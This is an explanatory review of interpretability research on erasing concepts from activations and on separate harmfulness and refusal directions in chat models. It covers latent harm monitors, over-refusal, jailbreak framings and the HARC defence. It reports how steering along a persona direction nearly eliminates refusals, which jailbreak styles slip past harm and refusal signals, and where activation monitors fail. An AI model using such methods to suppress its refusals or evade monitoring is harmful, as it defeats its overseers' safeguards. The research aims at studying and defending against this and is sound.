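Adversarial removal changes the network instead of editing its activations afterwards. The developer trains the network and a probe together. Training adjusts the probe's weights to predict the concept, and the network's weights to perform well on the main task while raising the probe's error. If the probe's accuracy falls to chance, the developer concludes that the concept has been removed.

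Kumar and colleagues show that this conclusion doesn't follow. In their example, the network reduces the two features to one number, each person's position along a chosen direction. A direction purely along profession gets every profession right and leaves the gender probe at 50%. A slanted direction that includes some gender does the same, but with a larger margin for profession. Training therefore selects the slanted direction, and the finished classifier uses gender.

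They prove that such a rival exists whenever the concept helps classify the examples nearest the main task's boundary. The rival keeps part of the concept, but it gives the probe the same accuracy as the correct solution does and has a larger margin on the main task. Under further assumptions about those examples, it also scores better on the combined objective, so training would move away from the correct solution even if it started there.

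INLP tends to destroy performance on the main task because its probe puts weight on features unrelated to the concept, and INLP removes those too. Adversarial removal tends to leave the concept in place because it relies on a probe's failure, which is weak evidence that the concept is gone.

### The experiments of 2022

To test the theorems, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that did not use the concept. They trained each one on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help it predict the labels. Removing the concept should therefore leave the classifiers' accuracy unchanged.

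One dataset was MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task was to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, and the concept was whether the second contains a negation word such as "nobody" or "never". In another, synthetic dataset, the task was to spot number words and the concept was sentence length. The concept labels in both datasets are correct by construction. Two sets of tweets used the author's gender or race as the concept. Those labels are less certain because annotators judged gender from names and photographs, and software inferred race from wording and location.

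They varied how often the task label and the concept label went together, starting at half the time, which means no association. On the synthetic sentences, INLP reduced main-task accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, at every level of association, and did so faster when the association was stronger. On MultiNLI, the same happened whenever the labels were associated. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60% in those cases.

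Users of INLP often stop as soon as performance on the main task starts to drop. In the synthetic data, with the two labels agreeing 80% of the time, this happened after about seven projections. By then, changing only the length of a sentence moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the classifier had not used length at all before the removal began.

According to the theorem, activations could shrink to zero, but in the real models they only got shorter. Kumar and colleagues think the activations did not reach zero because they also contain features unrelated to either label, which would not help any probe.

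Adversarial training did somewhat better on MultiNLI, where it reduced the classifier's reliance on the concept but left it well above zero. On the tweets it made no significant difference. The measure of reliance compared the classifier's accuracy with that of a clean classifier on examples that go against the usual association. Adversarial training also caused classifiers that had been clean to start using the concept. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that tracked the association between the labels. Even a perfect removal would have left it there, because the main-task features alone predict the concept that well, so a developer watching the probe could not have told whether the removal had worked.

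Researchers had also used INLP to test what a model relies on. In this test, called amnesic probing, a drop in accuracy after a concept is removed counts as evidence that the model was using it. But accuracy also dropped for the clean classifiers, which did not use the concept. Above-chance probe accuracy is also unreliable evidence that activations encode a concept. A probe for negation beat chance on activations that did not encode negation, once negation and contradiction were correlated in its training data.

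The experiments on MultiNLI and the tweets used about 10,000 examples per dataset and tested BERT and RoBERTa, language encoders from 2018 and 2019 that are far smaller than today's chatbots. The synthetic experiment used 1,000 sentences and ready-made word vectors instead of a language encoder. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about current models. But the lemma does not depend on size, and neither does the check that Kumar and colleagues recommend, which is to apply any removal method to a model that doesn't use the concept and see whether anything changes.

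### Erasure without a trained probe

The main response was to remove the concept without training a probe. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) starts from a goal called linear guardedness. A set of activations is linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the label achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss, which includes the losses commonly used to train probes.

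They proved this holds exactly when the two groups have the same average activation, or equivalently, when every component of the activations has zero covariance with the label. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a convex loss, replacing every activation with its group's average cannot raise a linear predictor's average loss. When the averages are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every example, so a constant guess does at least as well.

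This theorem implies that plain projection along a difference of means is enough for the guarantee, even though it left 0.36 of the harm signal in place in the example with commands and questions.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, reaches equal averages with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. It centres the activations, rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the direction that goes with the label, and reverses the rescaling. For a label with two values the result is

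r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where d is the difference of means, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the whole dataset. The fraction is a number that measures how much of the concept an activation contains, and the formula subtracts that multiple of d. In the terms that Haufe and colleagues used for brain recordings, LEACE reads with the filter and removes along the pattern. Plain projection uses one direction for both. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept along a steering vector coincides with LEACE when the activations have zero mean and unit covariance, a condition that the running example doesn't meet because phrasing varies more than harm.

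LEACE replaces INLP's long series of steps with a single step. Its formula uses only averages and covariances, so the examples nearest the boundary no longer have special influence. In the example of the teachers and lawyers, LEACE leaves every profession reading unchanged, and people of the same profession end up at the same point whatever their gender.

Later layers of a language model are not linear, so a guarantee against linear predictors doesn't cover everything they could compute. Belrose and colleagues argue that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary because networks seem to store many features linearly. They apply LEACE at every layer so that later layers can't recover what was erased at earlier ones, and they used this method to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information. Their argument is reasonable, but nobody has proved it for a concept like harm.

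### What LEACE removes and what it leaves

The result is worse in the example with commands and questions. We assume equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, with commands making up 90% of the harmful ones and 40% of the harmless ones, as before. The table lists the harm reading first and the phrasing reading second.

| Prompt | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.375) |
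| Harmless question | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.375) |
| Harmful command | (1, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.125) |
| Harmless command | (0, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.875) |

Every prompt now has the same harm reading, which plain projection did not achieve, and the mean squared change is 0.39 instead of 1.49. Real harm readings would be noisier and would not match exactly. But phrasing has also shifted by 0.375, up or down, because the guarantee requires zero covariance between the label and every component, and phrasing was correlated with the label. LEACE does not distinguish components that belong to the concept from those that merely accompany it in the data.

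A classifier with more than one threshold can also still recover the label. The prompts alternate between harmful and harmless down the phrasing column, so three thresholds are enough to classify every prompt correctly. Even a single threshold does better than guessing if someone sets it by hand. Calling everything above 1.5 harmless and the rest harmful is correct for 70% of prompts. A probe trained in the usual way would not find that threshold, because its best weight under a convex loss is zero. The theorem concerns average loss, not the number of correct answers, so "No linear classifier can recover the label" slightly overstates it.

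Among commands alone, a linear probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, since harmless commands lie at 1.875 and harmful ones at 1.125. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some trace of this kind is unavoidable. If harmful and harmless commands had the same average activation, and harmful and harmless questions did too, the overall averages of harmful and harmless prompts would differ by half the distance between commands and questions, because commands are 50 percentage points more common among the harmful prompts. LEACE requires that difference to be zero, which is possible only if commands and questions also have the same average. When two labels are associated, an eraser that equalises the overall averages must therefore either wipe out the linear signal for the other label or leave the concept readable within that label's groups. Another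 method, SPLINCE, equalises the averages while deliberately preserving the covariance with the task label, so by the same theorem it must leave such traces.

He and colleagues work with medical images. A hospital might want to share the activations that an image model computes from chest X-rays, so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung, while hiding whether a patient has a chest tube. Collapsed lungs and chest tubes are strongly associated. After they applied LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In tests on photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes, similar traces remained in all four image models they examined.

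The paper's variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each diagnosis and leaves in any information about the removed concept that the diagnosis itself carries. With it, linear classifiers recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy they had lost under LEACE. In the running example, the same approach would compare harmful commands with harmless commands, and harmful questions with harmless questions, so that each pair differs only in harm. But this requires labels for phrasing, and a developer who had those could have used them to balance phrasing across the harmful and harmless prompts from the start.

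### A nonlinear guarantee and its price

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a method meant to prevent any classifier, linear or nonlinear, from recovering the concept. It trains an encoder to turn an activation into a shorter code, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept label. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises any statistical dependence between the code and the label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't have to contain it.

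One proof assumes that an activation is the product of two statistically independent ingredients, the concept and everything worth keeping. Under that assumption, if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is fully independent of the label, the code holds everything in the activation except the concept, and no classifier of any kind can recover the label from the code.

Harm is probably not independent of the information we want to keep. Knowledge of poisons, weapons or computer security is useful in many settings, but it turns up more often in harmful requests than in harmless ones. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when a concept overlaps with useful information, nobody can erase all of the concept and keep all of the information. In a simulation, they tied the concept more and more closely to one of three useful quantities. A trained classifier stayed at chance on the concept throughout,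 and the two unrelated quantities survived almost intact, but the related one became steadily harder to recover. They regard this as graceful behaviour, which is fair when the association is weak, but if harm were closely tied to medical knowledge, erasing harm would also erase much of that knowledge.

The guarantee also describes an ideal that training only approximates. On biographies, with activations from BERT, classifiers recovered gender from the code about 56% of the time, close to the 53.7% from always guessing the larger group. They still predicted profession with about 74% accuracy. But on tweets, a statistical test still found some dependence on race in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000, though in none of the samples of 1,000.

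Their experiment on toxicity studies the concept closest to harm. They took prompts that an automatic toxicity score rated clearly toxic or clearly harmless (a later section covers the biases of such scores), balanced the two groups and collected a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations at the last token of each prompt. Then they edited the activations with several methods and trained new probes to tell the toxic prompts from the harmless ones. The percentages below are the accuracy of those probes, which measures how well they can still recover the label after the edit. Chance is 50%.

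| Edit | Probes on the edited activations | Probes after undoing the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | – |
| MiMiC, an existing method | 71.3% | 84.9% |
| Replacement by Simai and colleagues | 77.1% | 77.1% |

MiMiC shifts and rescales the activations of one group so that their average and covariance match those of the other. As with the adversarial training of 2022, a low probe score here doesn't prove erasure. Probes score 71.3% on the edited activations, about the same as the 71.4% possible from a prompt's topic alone, which at first makes MiMiC look like the better eraser. But anyone who knows the formula can reverse the edit, and the score then rises almost to that for untouched activations. Reversing an edit can't create information, so the missing 13.6 points must still have been in the edited activations, in a form that the first probes failed to detect.

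Simpler methods did worse. After activation addition (plain steering), the probes reached 100%, higher than with no edit. The edit probably treated toxic and harmless prompts differently, which made them easier to tell apart.

The method of Simai and colleagues compresses each activation into a code of 512 numbers, so the compression cannot be reversed exactly. Its 77.1% is still well above what topic alone would explain. This version also could not write usable text, because reconstruction errors accumulated from token to token. To generate text, they instead keep the original activation and add only the change in the decoder's output when the label switches from toxic to non-toxic. At moderate strength, this lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.163 to 0.074 with little loss of fluency. However, the guarantee applies to the code, not to the original activation,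 which this second version keeps.

They made the edit after the last layer because later layers partly undo an edit made at an earlier layer. These later layers can still attend to unedited previous tokens.

### The label and the data supplied

All of these guarantees, linear or nonlinear, apply only to the supplied label, on the distribution of examples that came with it. LEACE makes the class averages equal on the examples used to fit it, so a probe that scores at chance on those same examples confirms only that the calculation was correct. He et al. make this point about audits in general. An audit needs at least a fresh sample from the same distribution.

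A linear probe can recover the label again if the mix of prompts changes. Suppose a developer fits LEACE on the mix of commands and questions in the second table, and users then start to phrase harmful requests politely, so that only 10% of them are commands. If the developer keeps applying the old formula, harmful prompts now average −0.225 on phrasing and harmless ones 0.975, and a linear probe trained on the new mix would beat guessing. The edit cleared the harm axis but widened the gap on phrasing to 1.2, from 0.45 on this same mix before the edit.

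The theorems also hold regardless of what the label means. If labellers mark a prompt as harmful whenever it contains a violent word, LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can identify those prompts better than a constant guess. The question about the neighbour's tea then counts as harmless, and the information in its activation that reveals the poisoning can remain. The same guarantee would hold for a label that records whether the model refused a request.

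## Refusal directions and harmfulness directions

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so in most collections of prompts a model refuses nearly all the harmful ones and answers nearly all the harmless ones. The difference of means between the two groups therefore contains both what the model computes when a request is harmful and what it computes when it is about to refuse.

This is an extreme form of the earlier problem with commands and questions. Commands were 50 percentage points more common among the harmful prompts than among the harmless ones, and refusals are close to 100 points more common. To separate harmfulness from refusal, a researcher needs harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, but a well-trained model rarely does either.

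Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the single-direction account in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they computed several candidate directions as differences in mean activations between instructions labeled harmful and harmless. They kept the candidate that affected refusal most and found that intervening on it changes whether the model refuses. They call "refusal direction" a functional description and acknowledge that the direction could instead represent "harm" or "danger".

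The direction's name matters because a refusal direction may not detect harm. In one example, adding the direction made the model decline a question about the benefits of yoga because such information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, in which case it could serve as a harm detector. Or it may have only triggered a refusal, and the model cited danger because it usually does so when refusing. The detector would then miss harmful requests whenever the model was willing to comply with them, which is when an operator most needs it.

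### Two positions in the prompt

Software wraps each message to a chat model in a template, whose last few tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the template. Activations at both positions can reflect the whole request, and the template tokens are always the same, so they add no information about what the user wants. Any difference between the two sets of activations must come from what the model computed in between.

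They collected harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, and located the cluster of activations that each kind forms. Then they took the less usual cases, harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, and checked which cluster each kind was closer to.

| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the template |
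|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

Activations at the end of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, regardless of whether the model refuses it, while activations at the end of the chat template cluster by whether the model refuses. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the cluster means at the end of the request, and the refusal direction is the same difference at the end of the template. In a Llama 2 model, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.1 between the two directions, which is an angle of about 84 degrees.

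Other models show a similar separation, but its size depends on where the directions are measured. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction measured further downstream. When both directions were taken at the end of the request, from overlapping sets of prompts, the cosine was 0.98 on rescaled activations. Reblitz-Richardson calls the second figure close to tautological, since nearly the same contrast defines both directions.

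*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model with a weak harm signal in its middle layers, both in English and in several Indic languages. The change that accompanies refusal grows towards the late layers and is almost orthogonal to the harm signal, with cosines of at most 0.10. Such a model can represent harm in every language and still refuse more consistently in some languages than in others.

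*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that harmless prompts the model refused overlapped with harmless prompts it answered along a refusal direction computed from harmful prompts. This fits less well with the last row of the table, which implies that the refused harmless prompts should have grouped with the other refused prompts. Some needless refusals may therefore arise differently from refusals of harmful requests.

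### The reply inversion task

Clusters show only that the two properties can be read from activations. Steering can test whether the directions do different things, but a higher refusal rate doesn't show that they do, because adding either direction to a harmless request makes the models refuse it.

Zhao and colleagues therefore built a task in which the refusal and harmfulness directions should push the model toward opposite answers. They put the request into a sentence about what the user wants and append the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A word like "Certainly" ordinarily opens a helpful reply and "No" a refusal, but in this task the correct answer for a harmful request is "Certainly".

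| What the user wants | Answer without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

When the harmfulness direction is added, the model answers that making a cake could cause harm. If this were just a refusal direction, it would have pushed the answer towards "No". Adding the refusal direction doesn't change the answer about the cake, but this is weak evidence because "No" is both the correct answer and the one that resembles a refusal. The question about the bomb is a better test, because adding the refusal direction changes the model's correct answer, "Certainly", to "No", which taken literally means that making a bomb could not cause harm. A direction that makes the words of a refusal more likely would have this effect,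 but one that makes requests seem more harmful would not.

Readers objected that "No" isn't a refusal in this task, because it answers the question (wrongly, in the case of the bomb), and a model that refused would decline to answer. One reader argued that if adding the refusal direction mostly produces "No", it hasn't produced a refusal, which perhaps undermines the claim that the direction mediates refusal at all. The authors replied that "refusal rate" in this task means the rate of "No" answers, and that the direction is named for what it usually does. They hypothesized that models learn during fine-tuning to use certain tokens to refuse, and that the direction mostly carries the signal for producing those tokens. If the prompt didn't prescribe the two answers, they expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer something like "No".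 They left open whether models represent declining as anything more than producing such tokens.

The objection doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction, but it narrows the claim about the refusal direction. The experiment supports only a direction for refusal-like wording, which also makes the second reading of the yoga example more plausible.

The causal evidence for a harmfulness direction holds for some models but is doubtful for Llama-3.1-8B. When Reblitz-Richardson steered newer models along a harm direction, 33% of the judgements flipped in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. A second run on Llama matched the size of the change and added a random direction for comparison. In that run, the harm direction flipped no judgements and moved the replies towards "safe".

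### Latent Guard

If activations at the end of a request reflect harm and not the coming refusal, they could reveal harmful requests that the model is about to answer. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on this idea and called it Latent Guard. It compares a request's activation h with the average activation μ₊ of harmful requests and the average μ₋ of harmless ones. Its score is

average over layers of [cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)]

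and it flags the request if the score is zero or more.

The Latent Guard detector was tested on prompts that had already got past the models' refusals. On harmful requests that used persuasive arguments, it was right 75% of the time with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. Its signal remained largely unchanged after further training had taught a model to accept harmful instructions.

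The 75% is the share of harmful prompts caught. A detector that flagged everything would score 100%, so a fair comparison of detectors has to hold the number of false alarms constant. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) did this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, using 15 chat models and 38 detectors that read activations, including an exact copy of Latent Guard. They tested on existing harmful and harmless requests that they had reworded, made more persuasive or wrapped in jailbreak-style framing.

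Mishra and colleagues first checked whether the detectors follow harm or refusal, using requests on which two models disagree. Suppose model A refuses some of these requests and model B refuses the others. A score that depends only on the request ranks them in the same order for both models, so the better it predicts A's refusals, the worse it predicts B's. They combined the two predictions into a statistic that is exactly zero for such a score and positive if each model's score follows its own refusals. The statistic reaches 0.45 to 0.49 when the score is the model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal word.

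By this and two related tests, detectors at the end of the request were largely independent of each model's refusals, while detectors at the end of the template followed them. That confirms the separation between the two positions in many more models. (A tendency to refuse that all the models share would escape these tests, as Mishra and colleagues point out.)

Independence came with lower accuracy. When read at the end of the request, Latent Guard ranked the reworded prompts by harm less accurately in every model than a classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs. It also failed on persuasive framing, where it had earlier beaten Llama Guard 3. One likely reason is that the earlier test used only prompts the model had failed to refuse, so the model's own refusals could not catch any of them, whereas in the new test the model's refusals are a strong baseline.

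Detection was better at the end of the template, where a detector caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with the 32% that the model refused. Its threshold was set so that false alarms were as frequent as the model's own needless refusals. But the improvement tracked the model's own decision about whether to refuse. Some of it came from replies that hedged or refused in unusual words, which the automatic search for refusal phrases had counted as answers. Such a monitor can improve on the model's behaviour by catching near-refusals, but it can't catch a request that the model is entirely willing to answer.

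### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when they are asked about an attached picture they can't see, given an incomplete question, or asked to describe their childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 kinds of non-compliance from four datasets. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do or be, and two concern questions that are incomplete or have no determinate answer. The eleventh covers harmless questions that sound dangerous. For each kind, they computed a difference of means from 32 prompts of that kind and 32 harmless ones.

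The 11 directions were clearly different. Typical cosine similarities between them in Gemma-2-9B were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. The safety and policy directions were more similar to each other than to the directions for incomplete or unsupported requests.

Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that an unsteered model refuses exactly half of each group. Steering Gemma along any of the directions raised refusals to 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of harmless ones. No direction made a model noticeably better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Across three models, the refusal rate for harmful prompts never exceeded the rate for harmless ones by more than 7 percentage points.

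Part of this similarity is unsurprising, because a model that refuses everything gets half of the test prompts right, whichever direction is used to steer it. Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower steering strengths, though the directions for incomplete and unsupported requests took effect more gradually. Plain steering also shifts every request by the same amount, so even a perfect harm direction would, to a first approximation, act like a lower detector threshold and leave the order of the requests unchanged.

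The directions did differ in how they made the models refuse. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Directions from safety datasets produced warnings about harm and illegality.

To explain how different directions can have the same effect, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many separate latents. For each kind of refusal, they ranked latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small core of latents ranked highly for every kind, while a longer tail ranked highly for only one or a few and corresponded to particular styles or subjects, such as terse replies of "I don't understand" or legal disclaimers. A direction rebuilt from the top-ranked latents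 was close to the original difference of means, with average cosines of about 0.85 to 0.97. Steering with an average of these latents' directions produced the same trade-off, while random latents had much weaker effects.

A shared core could explain the measured angles. Suppose each direction has length 1 and is the sum of a core common to all kinds and a part of its own, with the core and the individual parts all orthogonal to one another. If the core accounts for a fraction q of the squared length, the cosine between any two directions is q, because only their cores overlap. Cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 would mean that the core makes up 40 to 60% of the squared length. Adding any one of the directions would then move an activation by √q, or 0.63 to 0.77 units, along the core. If the core controls whether the model refuses and the rest controls the wording, directions that differ this much will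 raise refusals about equally.

The core may not represent harm. Joad and colleagues took the activations from just before the reply, where other studies find a representation of the coming refusal, and they leave earlier positions to future work. A language model labeled the latents, and it gave some of them a label about harm in one dataset and a label about missing capabilities in another.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, separated the wording of a refusal from the decision to refuse. They chose requests about the model's hidden instructions, which Gemma-2-9B already declined to answer, usually by describing itself as an AI assistant. They then steered the model by adding the difference between its mean activations on harmful and neutral prompts. The model still declined, but its use of words about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to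 10.37 per 100 tokens. A random direction of the same size gave at most 2.16. When asked only to reveal its safety guidelines, the steered model replied that it would not assist in "any illegal or harmful activities".

The experiment used only ten prompts per group to compute the direction and ten to test it. All ten test prompts showed the effect, and a smaller Gemma model behaved similarly. A direction computed from harmful prompts can thus introduce the vocabulary of safety refusals into a harmless conversation, so the warning about yoga doesn't show that the model had come to represent yoga as dangerous.

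### Is harmfulness a single direction?

The encoders for image prompts discussed in an earlier section spread unsafe terms over far more than one direction. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite for a language model in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a separate linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to weapons, and examined the space that the 55 weight vectors span. In nearly every layer, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length.

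That would suggest a single harm direction with small variations, but the design favours such a result. Each probe compared ten prompts about one kind of harm with the same ten safe prompts, so anything unusual about those ten enters all 55 probes. If each vector has a common part and an orthogonal part of its own, a common part about 4.3 times as long as the individual one is enough to reach 95%. The common part may be harm, or it may be whatever sets one dataset's prompts apart from ten everyday instructions. Two observations point to the second explanation. The probes' accuracy fell from 90% on similar prompts to 65% on other datasets, and the words that scored highest on unrelated text included "website", "say" and, for weapons, "Halifax". (Probes that learn phrasing return in a later section.)

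The 55 directions also did not capture all the information that probes could use to detect harm. After Shah and colleagues projected out a probe's direction, a newly trained probe could still detect the same kind of harm with high accuracy.

Removing the entire subspace from the model while it answered 100 harmful prompts raised the share of safe responses from 89% to 91%, a difference of two responses. Removing only the dominant direction had the same effect. This is weak evidence either way, because a model that is safe 89% of the time has little room to improve. It also isn't obvious that removal should help, since a model that no longer represents the harm in a request may be less likely to refuse it. Steering along the dominant direction had a larger effect, lowering the success rate of one automated attack from 94% to 50%.

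The comparison of positions in the prompt also showed that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. One refusal direction might therefore cover many kinds of harmful request even if the model represents the harms in several ways.

### What feeds refusal and what can block it

If recognising harm and refusing are separate, something has to connect them. To find the connection, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests that differ in moral content, then measured how much the model's refusal signal and moral judgement shifted as a result. In OLMo-3, an open model whose training stages are public, swapping 16 directions of moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Swapping just three directions affected refusal as much as swapping 16, and swapping a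 single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and not on most of the moral content used in moral judgement.

The sample was 42 pairs of requests, and one estimate of the gap between judgement and refusal has a confidence interval that includes zero. The result also differed in Llama-3.1-8B, where the exchange reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals appear to draw on moral content broadly. A correction that assumes that refusal follows one harm signal may work in the first model but fail in Llama-3.1-8B.

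A model's refusals can also fail at a stage after the harm signal has had its effect. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting instructions to be compliant with instructions not to be. This direction was far from the reverse of the refusal direction, with cosines of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Steering along it still cut Llama's refusals of harmful prompts from 97% to 2%. Putting the refusal direction back at later layers partly restored refusals, but putting it back at an early layer did not. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal, but that the persona determines whether it reaches the output.

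Their strongest evidence is weaker than it looks. Projecting out the persona direction returned refusals to 97%, but they did this at the same layer where they had just added it, which largely cancels the addition. Projecting it out somewhat later is a more informative test, and it returned refusals to 86%, while projecting out a random direction had no effect. This shows that the added persona still acts on refusal in the later layers, but not that a persona normally controls refusal in an unsteered model.

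Refusals also fell by more than harmful answers rose. Of the steered Llama model's outputs, 56% were incoherent or only partly leaked information, and 42% counted as real compliance. In one condition, a safety classifier marked 98% of the outputs as unsafe, while a second judge, which scores how harmful a response is, rated under 1% as successful attacks. Measuring only the refusal rate would count all of these outputs as the same failure.

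### Training harmfulness and refusal to go together

Chua and colleagues treat the gap between the two directions as a weakness to repair. They projected successful jailbreak prompts onto both directions in Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the model to play an unrestricted character left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low. Rewording a request step by step left the harm signal low and the refusal signal high. Disguising the request as a programming task lowered both. The second result is hard to reconcile with the single-direction account, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was high.

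They also computed directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply. For the refusal direction, they compared refused and answered versions of the same harmful prompts, which keeps the subject of the request constant and so avoids much of the original confound. While the model was writing its harmful replies, both signals reappeared under the character and rewording attacks but stayed weak under the programming attack.

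Their method, HARC, fine-tunes the model so that both signals appear on harmful prompts and neither appears on harmless ones. Let p₁ be the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p₂ the cosine between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. Training minimises

- on harmful prompts: max(0, m − p₁) + max(0, m − p₂)
- on harmless prompts: max(0, p₁) + max(0, p₂)

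The first sum reaches zero only when both cosines are at least a chosen margin m, and the second only when neither cosine is positive. Similar terms apply to the reply. Another term trains the model to refuse harmful prompts explicitly, and the last keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. Refusal and the harm signal rise together because both are trained with the same label, not because the formulas make refusal depend directly on the harm signal.

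The table shows results for two models. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same prompts as HARC. RepBend is an earlier method that also reshapes activations. The first column of numbers averages over four kinds of attack, including the programming attack, which the second column shows separately.

| Model and training | Average attack success | Programming attack | Refusals of harmless XSTest questions |
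|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama, RepBend | 7.8% | 29.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, RepBend | 1.9% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

RepBend stopped more attacks, but mostly by refusing nearly everything. HARC reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals of XSTest questions. On a second over-refusal test, the rate rose slightly for Llama, from 7.4 to 8.1%, and fell for Qwen, from 9.4 to 4.2%. It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the two directions, because ordinary fine-tuning lacked the term that preserves answers to harmless prompts, and that term alone could explain part of the lower over-refusal.

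The programming attack remained the hardest to defend against because HARC strengthens an existing harm signal, and prompts disguised as code produce little of that signal. Chua and colleagues suggest including such prompts when computing the directions. They did not test attackers who know about the method. They found that someone with access to the model's weights can undo it with a little further training.

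HARC markedly increases the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions in the layers it trains. This is the intended effect, but a detector that tracks harm independently of refusal would probably be harder to build for such a model.

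## Toxicity classifiers and the directions derived from them

Researchers can label a few hundred harmful requests by hand, but datasets of abusive language are much larger, so they mostly label those with a toxicity classifier. This is a model trained on human ratings to score how rude, hateful or abusive a text is. Researchers have most often used Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered for free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it.

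A language model's toxicity direction is often based on a classifier score of this kind. The direction can then contain the classifier's errors as well as any error from averaging or projecting.

### From comments to a score

Developers ask several people to rate each comment in a set taken from online discussions. Perspective's options are "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" and "not toxic". A common training target is the share of raters who chose a toxic label, so a comment that three out of ten people found toxic has a target of 0.3. Developers then train a language model to predict this number from the text.

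Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity covers comments that are both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to raters required only one of these two conditions. A rude joke that is unlikely to drive anyone away therefore falls outside the definition, but a rater who follows the instructions will mark it as toxic, and the classifier will learn from that label.

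The score is the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.7 isn't necessarily more abusive than one that scores 0.5. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so they aren't the probabilities of toxicity on an ordinary forum. If only 5% of a forum's comments are toxic and nothing else differs, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 11%.

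Perspective also scores each text without its context, so an insult between friends gets the same score as the same words from a stranger. It uses only the first 501 characters of each text.

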